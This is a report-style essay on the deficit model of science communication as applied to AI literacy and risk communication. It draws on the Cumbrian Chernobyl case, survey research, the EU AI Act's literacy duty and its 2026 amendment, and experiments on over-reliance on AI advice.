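# The deficit model in AI literacy programmes and AI risk communication

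## The deficit model and how to recognise it

The deficit model is the assumption that people hold the wrong attitude to a science or technology because they lack knowledge of it, and that supplying the knowledge will change their attitude. This attitude is usually resistance, for instance to nuclear power or genetically modified food. On this view, anyone who understood the science would judge it much as the experts do. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, cite the catchphrase "to know science is to love it" as a summary of the idea.

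Social scientists have criticised the deficit model for more than thirty years, mostly in relation to other sciences. It matters for artificial intelligence because governments, companies and campaigners now work hard to teach people about AI and to warn or reassure them about it. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and harms. The European Union's AI Act obliges organisations that supply or use AI systems to support AI literacy among their staff. Risk communication is the exchange of information about a danger between those who assess or create it and those who may bear it. A course for office workers belongs under AI literacy, while a developer's statement about the hazards of its next model is risk communication. Either may or may not rest on the deficit model. *Science Communications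 for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hudson and Franklin, 2023) argues that AI literacy efforts have followed the model, passing simplified expert knowledge down to users with little regard for what they already know. This claim is about the whole field, so it still needs checking against particular programmes.

British critics coined the term "deficit model" around 1990 as a criticism. *Digging for the roots of the deficit model* (Nerlich, 2017) traces it to a footnote in which the sociologist Brian Wynne says that he first used the name in a draft paper for a workshop at Lancaster in May 1988. Wynne was criticising the campaign for "public understanding of science", which had grown after a 1985 report by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Nerlich looked for people who had defended the view and found few. The Royal Society had argued that a better informed public would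 make better decisions, but had expressly denied that this meant the "right" ones. Wynne and his co-author Robin Millar did give one clear example in 1988, J. H. Fremlin, whose book on the risks of power production had attributed public worry about energy supplies to ignorance fed by ill-informed media. Since hardly anyone applies the label to their own work, critics who apply it to a programme should give some evidence that the programme works that way.

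### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known case against the deficit model is Wynne's own. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor onto the British uplands, including the fells of Cumbria in north-west England, where farmers make their living selling lambs. Wynne and colleagues later interviewed these farmers at length, and Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes what officials had told them and how they had interpreted it.

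At first, scientists and ministers said the fallout would have no effects worth mentioning. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and said the ban would last about three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains the basis for this forecast. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, halving the level in their bodies about every twelve days, and scientists expected the soil to lock up the rest before it reached new grass. In late July the government made the ban indefinite. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, twenty-six years after they began.

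The scientists were mistaken about the soil. They had studied caesium in lowland clay, which binds it chemically and keeps it away from plant roots, but the fells are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile. Grass took it up, lambs ate the grass, and the caesium returned to the ground, where grass took it up again. The experts took about two years to realise this. Through the summer of 1986 they kept predicting that levels would soon fall, and advised farmers to hold on to their lambs. Some who did lost compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

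The farmers could not have corrected the soil chemistry, but they knew a lot that was relevant to the advice. Officials told them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys. Valley grass is scarce on a hill farm, and a full crop of lambs would have stripped it in days and damaged the next year's breeding. One official talked about feeding the sheep imported fodder such as straw, which the farmers had never seen sheep eat. When scientists wanted to test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, they fenced sheep into small plots on the fellside. The farmers warned that sheep used to open fell would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the trial for the reason they had given.

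The sharpest dispute was over where the caesium came from. Many farmers suspected that some of it came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex formerly called Windscale, on the coast below these fells. Scientists replied that the mix of caesium isotopes on the fells matched fallout from Chernobyl. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old material contains relatively little of it. The ratio of 137 to 134 was about ten to one in a typical Sellafield sample and about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout. A believer in the deficit model would conclude that a farmer who still blamed Sellafield had not understood the argument.

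When the interviewers asked doubtful farmers to explain themselves, many talked about the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, much of which the authorities had kept secret. The interviewers first thought the farmers were failing to answer the question, then realised they were explaining why they did not trust the authorities' word. The farmers had also asked the agriculture ministry for measurements taken on the fell tops before 1986, but had received figures for other places or later dates. Officials eventually conceded that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

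People who cannot check a claim about isotopes can still check the record of the person making it. By the late summer of 1986, the advisers' record was poor. Two confident forecasts had failed within weeks, and nobody had admitted a serious error. The advisers had also shown that they knew little about the one subject farmers could judge for themselves. Given this evidence, it was reasonable for farmers to discount the advisers' next confident statement.

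The farmers were not right about everything. Some believed the government had always known how long the contamination would last, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that its scientists had used the wrong soil. Wynne also grants that some expected more certainty than science could have given in such an emergency. He explains both sides' conduct as a defence of their social identities. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* accepted the facts about the soil and the fenced sheep but was unconvinced by this explanation. The case against the deficit model does not depend on it, because the case needs only the facts about who knew what and who had earned belief.

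The story is not an argument against giving people information either. As Nisbet tells it, officials in 1986 assumed that lay people could not cope with uncertainty, so they gave false reassurance. Trust recovered in part when farmers helped take the measurements and discussed the readings with the monitoring teams, although mistrust of central government never went away. Scientists from a nearby research institute earned a good reputation by speaking plainly about what they did not know.

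### Two findings from surveys

Surveys across many countries are better evidence of how knowledge and attitudes are related in general than one community in one emergency. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries, taken between 1989 and 2004. The surveys included quiz questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, and questions about attitudes to science. After controlling for age, sex and education, the overall association was 0.08, meaning that a person whose knowledge score is one standard deviation higher than another's will on average be 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. The association was 0.14 between general science knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole, about zero for genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science.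 However, knowledge of biology in particular predicted somewhat more favourable views of genetically modified food.

Allum and colleagues call the relationship between scientific knowledge and attitudes to science "shallow but broad". Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) support the claim of breadth in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, which reports a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. These results weaken the case for expecting general science lessons to win support for a particular technology, but they do not show that knowledge is irrelevant. They also do not establish the direction of cause, since people who already like science may learn more about it.

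The other study examined a risk that experts think the public worries about too little. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their skill with numbers. If ignorance caused the lack of worry, people with higher scores should have worried more, but they worried very slightly less. Ratings differed much more by values. People who favoured equality and collective provision gave an average rating of 7.4, while people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom from interference gave 3.15. Concern rose a little with test scores in the first group and fell in the second, so the groups were furthest apart among the highest scorers. The gap also widened with test scores for nuclear power.

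Kahan and colleagues suggest that people use their reasoning skill to fit the evidence to their group's view, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but may lose that person friends. They call this interpretation provisional, and it does need testing by experiment, because the study measured people at only one point in time. The study does undermine the idea that Americans disagreed about climate change because half of them were bad at science. Knowledge of climate science itself may still matter, since the quiz was about electrons and antibiotics. We can also infer little from the study about subjects that have not yet become a sign of group loyalty, and we would need evidence about AI to know whether it is one of them.

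### Why the assumption keeps coming back

Simis and colleagues give four reasons why scientists in particular return to the deficit model. Their training teaches them to change their minds when the data change, and they expect the same of others. Few science degrees cover communication or how people form opinions. Many scientists also see the public as unlike themselves. When researchers at a large American university wrote down what "the public" brought to mind, three quarters of the coded answers described a group that did not include the writer, although only 18% were disparaging. Lastly, the model suits policy makers because it treats a dispute about trust or values as a lack of education, and politicians of every party can support fixing that through existing schools.

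The data behind this are thin. They come from one university, and the survey found only a weak link between respect for social science and doubt about the deficit model, and only for nanotechnology. The point about policy is supported by argument, not data, but it seems the most relevant to AI. A government can pay for a course much more easily than it can settle who should control a technology. The habit also extends beyond scientists and officials. In *Use of the deficit model in a shared culture of argumentation*, Wright and Nerlich studied arguments over foot-and-mouth disease and found lay people using versions of the same model when they called on scientists to communicate better.

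### Three claims and four questions

Disputes about the deficit model often go wrong because the name covers three separate claims: that people lack knowledge of a subject, that this lack explains their attitude to it, and that information will change that attitude.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. A quiz can show whether people lack knowledge. To show that this lack explains their attitude, a researcher must at least compare people who know more with people who know less, and rule out other causes. To show that information changes attitudes, a researcher has to give people information and see whether their attitudes change. One claim can also be true when another is false. Neither the Cumbrian farmers nor the scientists knew how caesium behaves in peat, but that is not why the farmers distrusted the ministry. A shopper who came to dislike modified food while knowing nothing about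 it may still dislike it after a biology course. Information may also change an attitude that ignorance did not cause. Some farmers might have trusted the ministry more if it had said frankly what it had and had not measured on the fell tops.

The two survey studies address whether ignorance explains attitudes. Neither gave participants information, so neither can show that informing people is futile, although critics of the deficit model sometimes write as if they did. Besley and Yeo make this complaint in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is* (2026). They argue that the evidence shows only that textbook knowledge is weakly related to favourable attitudes, and that well-designed messages, even one-way ones, can change what people believe and feel when they cover topics such as risks and benefits, what other people do, and whether the source deserves trust.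 Yeo also co-authored *The lure of rationality*, so this correction comes from a critic of the deficit model.

With the claims apart, one can ask of any programme or message:

1. Does it say that people lack knowledge?
2. Does it explain their attitude by that lack?
3. Does it expect information to bring them round to the sponsor's view?
4. Does it leave the sponsor nothing to learn or change?

This four-question test was devised for this report and is not an established instrument. The first three questions follow the three claims. The fourth comes from Cumbria, where officials acted as though only they had useful knowledge.

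If the answer is yes only to the first question, the programme is ordinary teaching. A hospital that shows its nurses where the scan-reading software tends to fail is telling them something they did not know, without implying anything about why they like or dislike the software. Four yeses make a clear case of the deficit model. Mixed answers call for judgement. For example, a campaign that hopes to persuade but would change course if its audience raised a good objection is ordinary advocacy. The test does not settle whether a message is true. Nor does it show that the sponsor is wrong about the audience, since ignorance sometimes does explain what people think. Four yeses mean that the sponsor has assumed this explanation without checking it.

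### Concern as ignorance, calm as ignorance

Both promoters and critics of AI can make this assumption. A company or ministry that wants people to adopt AI may think they are worried because they don't understand how it works, while a campaigner who wants them to demand limits may think they are calm because they don't know the dangers. Both versions have precedents. Fremlin thought that people feared nuclear power because they knew too little, and Kahan and colleagues tested the theory that people were unconcerned about climate change for the same reason.

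A firm that sells AI booking software to doctors' surgeries might send patients this message: "Uneasy about AI at your surgery? Most people are, until they see how it works. Watch our five-minute film and you will find there is nothing to worry about." This message has four signs of the deficit model. The firm tells patients that they do not know how the software works, attributes their unease to that, promises that a film will end it, and offers no way to reply or any suggestion that the software might change. A patient might understand the software perfectly well and still object that a private company now holds her appointment history, or that nobody answers the telephone any more, and the film would not address either objection.

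Another invented example is a leaflet from a group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors: "If AI does not frighten you, you have not been told the truth. Read these ten facts and you will sign our petition." The answer to every question is again yes. The group assumes that calm readers lack knowledge, expects the facts to make them sign, and does not consider that it might learn something from a reader who stays calm. Such a reader may know all ten facts but think the forecasts behind them are weak, or may expect regulators to cope.

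Both sponsors could get a better result without changing any facts. The firm could add to its film that patients may book through a person instead, and that the surgery will consider their complaints when it decides in the spring whether to renew the contract. The group could mark which of its ten facts specialists dispute, and ask readers who remain unworried to write in and say why.

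## The case for training people who use AI, and the EU duty built on it

Suppose a logistics company advertises for a warehouse supervisor and receives 400 applications. It has bought software that scores each application from 0 to 100, and its recruiter plans to interview the twenty highest scorers. One applicant ran a large warehouse in Turkey for six years, but the software does not recognise her qualifications and gives her 31. The recruiter cannot tell from the score alone whether it is right. She will find this applicant only if she knows that the software handles foreign qualifications badly and opens those applications herself.

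The case for training people who use AI starts from situations like this one. Different AI systems fail in different ways, and users cannot work these out from general experience. The argument holds whatever users think of AI. Without knowing about the foreign qualifications, a recruiter who admires the software will accept the score, and one who despises it may disregard every score, including those that would have corrected her own mistakes. Training may leave both opinions unchanged, since changing them is not its aim.

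The argument for making such training compulsory depends on who is harmed by a mistake. When an employer uses AI to score job applicants, a rejected applicant cannot see her score, and the employer may never learn that it turned away its best candidate. An employer that pays for training therefore gets only part of the benefit, and tends to favour training whose benefits it notices, such as faster work. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, observes that corporate training often puts productivity and tool use first, although responsible use also requires staff to understand how systems fail and whom they can harm. It cites Eurostat figures to show how fast the need is growing: among EU firms with at least ten staff, the share using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

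Interface bases training needs on what people do with AI, regardless of their seniority or technical background. Everybody in an organisation should know which AI systems it uses and that these can produce fabricated or biased output. People whose jobs require AI should also know their system's particular weaknesses and how to check its output. Those who operate or oversee high-risk systems, a legal category that includes recruitment software, should be able to recognise a malfunction, detect bias and judge when to override the system. The recruiter belongs in this last group and so needs more training than a senior accountant who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up an email.

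Training helps only if the recruiter has the time and authority to use what she has learnt. If her manager allows one afternoon for 400 applications, she will interview the top twenty whatever the course taught her. Supporters of training can accept this.

### From ensuring literacy to supporting it

The EU's AI Act turns the competence argument into a legal duty. Article 3(56), which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy and names providers, deployers and affected persons as the groups who need it. AI literacy should enable them to make an "informed deployment" of AI systems and to recognise AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal,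 non-professional activity. In the example, the software firm is the provider, the logistics company is the deployer, and the applicants are affected persons, a term the Act does not define.

Article 4 sets out the duty, which binds only providers and deployers. Its original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to do their best to see that their staff, and anyone else who operated or used AI systems on their behalf, had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They had to take account of what these people already knew, the context in which the systems would be used, and the people on whom they would be used. The duty applied from 2 February 2025. The Act did not define a sufficient level.

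Lawyers also disagreed about which systems the duty covered. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the definition ties literacy to people's "rights and obligations" under the Act, and that the Act creates none for systems outside its risk categories. On this reading, a company that uses AI only to filter spam doesn't have to train its staff. Regulators have not adopted this limit and treat all providers and deployers as having the duty, whatever their size or sector. The dispute doesn't affect the recruiter, because recruitment software is in a risk category on any reading.

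In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, tried to take the duty away from organisations. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have required the Commission and the member states to foster AI literacy instead. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The Commission explained why in slides for national officials, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It described the duty as vague yet enforceable by fines, and predicted that existing training programmes would not suffer, because organisations would still be encouraged to run them.

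That prediction seems optimistic. Companies that had started training only because the law required it would have lost their reason to continue. The Commission also pointed out that deployers of high-risk systems would still have separate training obligations. But the same proposal postponed the high-risk rules, so for a time no binding rule in the AI Act would have required anybody to train the recruiter.

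In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected and recommended keeping the duty on the organisations that develop and use AI systems (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They said promotion by governments should add to this duty, not replace it. Two parliamentary committees also voted on 18 March to retain the duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, while adding that it guaranteed no particular level for any individual, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026). The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. The European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, describes the duty more loosely, as taking steps to help improve literacy. Parliament also wanted the Commission and the member states to support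 AI literacy in the wider population.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had favoured a voluntary model. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) describes the eventual compromise as a binding "obligation of means", a duty to make a suitable effort but not to achieve a particular result. The new text is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people as before, taking account of the same circumstances. They need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of member state representatives must recommend common objectives.

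A recital in the amending regulation (one of the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's reasons) justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. Under the old wording, an inspector could have asked whether the recruiter knew enough about the scoring software, but now the inspector can ask whether the company took suitable measures. A general film about the future of AI would probably still fall short, since the measures must fit her knowledge, her work and the applicants. But the company has probably complied if she attends a well-chosen course, even if she learns nothing from it.

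### Enforcement and guidance

National market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check whether products comply with EU rules, are mainly responsible for enforcement. According to Inside Privacy, their supervision starts in August 2026, eighteen months after the duty began to apply. Cabral noticed that the Act's list of fines leaves out Article 4. Member states may set their own penalties, so a company could be fined in one country for a failure that carries no fine in another. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, confirms that penalties depend on national law and adds that a sanction is more likely where there is proof that poor training led to an incident.

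The 2026 amendment made an exception for systems directly supervised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees advanced models. The Commission's proposal described these as mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms. The amended Act allows operators of these systems to be fined for infringing any applicable provision, including provisions not on the ordinary list. Read literally, the Act exposes a large AI developer to an EU fine for neglecting its staff's AI literacy, while the logistics company faces only whatever penalties its own country has set.

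The Commission wrote its 2025 answers for the old wording, but they are still a useful guide to what regulators expect. At a minimum, an organisation should ensure that its staff understand AI in general terms. It should also work out whether it is a provider or a deployer, identify the risks of its systems, and plan its training accordingly. It need not test anyone's knowledge or issue certificates, and an internal record is enough. However, telling staff to read the instructions may not be enough. Employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements, for example, should learn that such systems can make things up, which is known as hallucination.

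Germany's regulator, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), has updated its guidance to match the new text. Its *AI literacy* advises organisations to first find out who works with which systems and at what risk, then design measures for those people, and afterwards keep records, evaluate the measures and update them. It requires no standard course, outside certificate or special AI officer, but it warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if somebody is harmed.

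To follow the guidance, the human resources manager at the logistics company might list everyone who uses the scoring software, including a temporary recruiter from an agency, who counts as a person acting on the company's behalf. She would ask the software firm where the scores are least reliable. Both recruiters would then rank fifty old applications without the software and discuss the cases where their rankings and its scores differ most. The manager would write down what they did and repeat the exercise when the software changes.

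This exercise might show that the software ranks applicants worse than the recruiters do. The company would then have to decide whether to keep the software, but the regulators' lists include no step for that decision. The Bundesnetzagentur wants organisations to evaluate their training, but the guidance is written as if the system will stay in use.

### The four questions, clause by clause

The staff duty in Article 4 presumes a gap in competence, so the answer to the first question, whether it treats people as lacking knowledge, is yes. The presumption is mild, because organisations have to take account of what their people already know, and the Commission accepts that someone with a degree or experience in AI development will normally need no further training. The article doesn't explain anyone's attitude to AI by a lack of knowledge or imply that trained staff will come to approve of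 the software, so the answers to the second and third questions are no.

The article does less well on the fourth question, whether the sponsor has anything to learn or change. An organisation must consider the people on whom it uses a system, but it does not have to ask them anything, or listen to its own staff when they return from a course with doubts about the system. It can therefore comply without learning anything itself. This is a weakness in the duty, but it does not make the article an example of the deficit model, because the article makes no claim about attitudes.

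The definition in Article 3(56) also passes, because it covers risks and possible harm as well as opportunities, so a person could become fully literate and think worse of AI than before. But the phrase "informed deployment" is an odd fit for affected persons. The applicant deploys nothing, so only the part of the definition about awareness can apply to her. The definition also omits the possibility that an informed organisation would decide not to deploy AI at all.

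Recital 20 of the original Act is broader, and its answers are less clear. It says the purposes of AI literacy are to obtain "the greatest benefits from AI systems", protect rights, health and safety, and enable "democratic control". It also suggests that literacy measures could improve working conditions and help sustain the "innovation path of trustworthy AI" in the EU. Greater use of AI is thus one of the intended results. But democratic control would mean little if citizens could only agree, and "trustworthy" describes a quality the systems should have rather than a feeling the public should acquire.

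Under the same recital, a European board should help promote "public awareness and understanding of the benefits, risks, safeguards, rights and obligations" of AI use. The answer to the first question is again yes, because raising awareness assumes that people lack it. But the recital does not attribute public doubts to ignorance. The answer to the third question is partly yes because of the hope for innovation, although the balanced list of topics counts against reading it as a plan to win people over. For affected persons, the recital specifies the knowledge needed to understand how decisions made with the help of AI will affect them, but it does not mention what they might know that would be useful to the people making the decisions.

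The official guidance promotes AI more strongly. The Bundesnetzagentur tells organisations that staff need a high level of literacy to make full use of AI's "undisputed potential". The recruiter may dispute the potential of her scoring software, and a course that began from this phrase would assume the answer to her question. The European Commission's general page on AI skills likewise lists literacy among measures to speed up the adoption of AI in industry and public services, although it also mentions dialogue with citizens. None of this justifies a yes to all four questions, since a government may want more people to use AI without believing that those who hesitate are ignorant. The risk lies in how others put the policy into practice, because a trainer whose success depends on adoption has a reason to treat a trainee's objection as something the course has failed to fix.

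### The people on whom the system is used

A different objection is that Article 4 gives affected persons neither training nor a voice, even though the definition includes them. The Commission answers that they benefit indirectly, because better trained staff will apply the Act properly. This is true, but only to a point. If the recruiter learns to open applications with foreign qualifications, the applicant from Turkey gets an interview without having to learn anything about AI. Requiring the company to train 400 applicants would also make little sense, and the training might well resemble the surgery's message promising patients they would find nothing to worry about.

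The indirect benefit to affected persons still depends entirely on the company. Parliament's proposal to support literacy in the wider population would have helped them directly, but the final Article 4 covers only help for organisations and common training objectives. Recital 20 still includes a sentence on public awareness, but a recital creates no duty.

Defenders of the Act reply that other articles protect affected persons by giving them rights to information and explanations. Most of these rights are not yet in effect. The dates for recruitment software are as follows.

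| Provision | What people get | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Notice that they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as an interview chatbot, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 26(7) | Notice to workers and their representatives before an employer uses a high-risk system at the workplace | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Notice that a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them | 2 December 2027 |
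| Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of the decision | 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 is unusual because the postponement did not affect it directly. But according to the Commission's slides, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so for now nobody has to give such an explanation. Article 50 is in force but does not help the applicant, because the scoring software worked on her application in the background and she never dealt with it herself.

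Many applicants may still not benefit from the rules after December 2027. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030, but private employers have no equivalent. A company that buys its scoring software next year and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore keep using it without owing applicants an explanation under Article 86.

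Applicants have some protection in the meantime. EU data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions that a machine makes alone. The logistics company might reply that its recruiter makes the decisions. However, in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the person using it relies on it heavily. Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority, but an applicant who does not know that software scored her has no reason to complain.

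The reply to the objection is sound in principle but weak at present, and it answers only half of the objection. A notice and an explanation tell the applicant what happened to her and may help her challenge it, but they give her no say in whether the company should score people at all. Workers are in a slightly better position because employers must inform their representatives before introducing a system, and the representatives can at least raise objections.

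### Whether training reduces over-reliance

The competence argument assumes that people who learn about AI will then use it more carefully. Interface states in the longer version of its brief that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. One obstacle is measurement. Interface cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests and questionnaires, which found that the validated ones were designed for students and general populations, so employers have no established way to check whether a course has worked.

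Experiments have addressed the narrower problem of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have been better. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned final-year secondary school pupils to two groups, one of which read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved mathematical puzzles using recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text made no significant difference. But pupils who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations.

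The text seems to have made pupils warier without making them better at telling good advice from bad. One short text is a weak form of training, and pupils solving puzzles have less at stake than a recruiter or a doctor. But a general explanation like this is the cheapest training an employer can offer under Article 4, and the result gives little reason to expect it to help much.

Longer training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, which included practice in judging AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for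 diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

These doctors had more training than most employees are likely to get, and bad advice still misled them. But the study did not test untrained doctors, who might have done much worse, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

A further difficulty is that higher AI literacy went with less accurate self-assessment in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026). In the first study, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, then estimated how many they had got right. They scored about three points better than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Participants who reported more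 technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less precisely. In a second study of 452 people, participants also overestimated how well they had done.

This finding does not show that training makes people overconfident, because the researchers trained no one and measured literacy by asking people to rate themselves. Someone who overrates their score on a logic test may overrate their knowledge of AI for the same reason. The finding is a bigger problem for the common practice of asking staff after a course whether they now feel able to use AI safely, because the most confident answers may come from the people who are worst at noticing their own mistakes.

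*No Thoughts Just AI* by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) is the study closest to the recruiter's situation. In this experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without the system, or with a version that had no racial preference, they chose candidates of all groups at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they favoured the same candidates in up to 90% of cases. Under some conditions, even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant did so. This supports one part of the competence argument, that a low opinion of a system does not protect its users from its errors.

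Some participants first completed a timed sorting task designed to reveal unconscious associations between race and status. Doing so made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes. The task was not a lesson about AI, and its effect was modest compared with the influence of the biased system. Still, the result suggests that what people do just before a decision can change how they make it.

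Information about a particular system's mistakes has a better record than general lessons. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong ran experiments with 225 participants in all, who identified fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds with an AI system's help. Short descriptions of where the system did well or badly could improve joint accuracy, both by helping people notice its failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were. An example would be telling the recruiter that her software misreads foreign qualifications. Somebody must first find out where the software fails, and that is work for the provider and the employer more than for the trainee.

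All of these were short experiments, and none tracked employees at work after a course. A large employer could do so at little cost. It could train half of its recruiters some months before the others, add to everyone's queue a few old applications that the software is known to have scored wrongly, and count how many each group catches.

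## The view that people fear AI because they do not understand it

Some supporters of AI literacy believe that much of the public's fear of AI comes from not understanding it. They expect that people who learn how it works and try it for themselves will become less afraid, as well as more careful. Parts of this view appear in several national literacy campaigns, but Article 4 of the EU AI Act does not depend on it.

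In some cases the belief is plainly right. A man who is losing his sight might refuse to use an AI app that reads his post aloud because he thinks somebody at the company reads each letter and types out the words. He would be wrong, and he would have to wait for his daughter's weekly visit to find out what the hospital had written. A short explanation and ten minutes with the app might end his fear and let him deal with his own post again.

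People can easily misunderstand how AI works. A chatbot produces text from statistical patterns in the data its developers trained it on, which is why it can answer the same question differently on different days. A customer is mistaken if she thinks that her bank's chatbot picks from answers written by staff, or that it can watch her through her laptop's camera. Such mistakes do not always cause fear, however. Someone who assumes that a chatbot looks up every answer in a checked database will trust it too much.

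History also offers mixed support for this view. In 1802, when smallpox vaccination was new, the cartoonist James Gillray drew patients with cows growing out of their bodies. Vaccination eventually wiped out the disease. But people accepted asbestos and leaded petrol for decades before they learnt to fear them. Sometimes a technology had to change before people accepted it. Passengers had good reason to fear early lifts, because the ropes could snap. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York and had the rope cut to show that his new brake would hold. His demonstration informed people, but it worked only because he had built the brake.

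Another argument is that people who know more about AI or use it more are often more favourable towards it. In *精准施策，弥合人工智能素养鸿沟*, an essay on closing China's AI literacy gap, Yan and Hu (2026) report that officials rate their own knowledge of AI higher than industrial workers rate theirs, and that the share of people strongly opposed to adopting AI is largest among industrial workers. If knowing more about AI makes people approve of it, teaching could help those who now miss out on its benefits.

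The view is most convincing when it claims only that some fears rest on particular false beliefs, and that leaving people with those beliefs does not help them. It does not cover some reasons for refusing, such as the surgery patient's objection to a private company holding her appointment history.

### What governments want from AI literacy

Few official documents state this view in full, and most are about skills, jobs and national competition. Nerlich similarly found few people who had defended the original deficit model.

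*Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025) is an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 23 April 2025. Trump used it to create a task force of cabinet secretaries and advisers, start a national AI competition for students, and direct money towards teacher training and apprenticeships. Its stated aims are a workforce ready for AI and continued American leadership. The order also says that early exposure "demystifies this powerful technology" and sparks curiosity, and the White House's *AI education* page lists young people's interest in AI as a goal alongside expertise. The order does not mention fear. "Demystifies" could mean "makes less frightening", but it could also mean correcting the excessive expectations that mystery can create.

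The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued a voluntary AI literacy framework on 13 February 2026 for employers, colleges, job centres and others who train workers. It recommends teaching how AI works, what people use it for, how to instruct it, how to check its output and how to use it responsibly. The department hopes that understanding the principles will "demystify AI" and support "more confident and accurate use". This seems to mean confidence in workers' own ability more than in the software, because the department also wants them to learn that AI can be confidently wrong. In one suggested exercise, workers give AI a routine task, compare the result with their usual work, and notice where human judgement is still needed.

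The framework is weaker on the fear of losing work. The department acknowledges that some workers worry about their job security, and replies that AI literacy can help them work alongside AI and advance their careers. This may be good advice for an individual, but if an accounts office needs three clerks instead of five once it has the software, training may determine which clerks stay without changing the number. A clerk could therefore worry about losing work because they understand what the software can do.

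In *TechAccess* (2026), the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, describes a programme more directly concerned with AI adoption. It plans up to 56 "coordination hubs", one for each state and territory and the District of Columbia. Each would receive $1 million a year for three years, with a possible fourth, at a total cost of $168 million to $224 million. The foundation promises to "dismantle barriers that slow AI adoption". It describes these barriers as poor infrastructure, weak coordination and too little capacity for education and training, and does not list public fear among them.

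The foundation also says that literacy starts with the questions "Why AI?" and "When AI?", which allows the answer "not here". The hubs may find that answer hard to give, because each is supposed to speed up the use of AI as well as stay neutral between its local partners. A small-town library that asked its hub whether to put a chatbot on the enquiry desk would be asking advisers hired to help install one.

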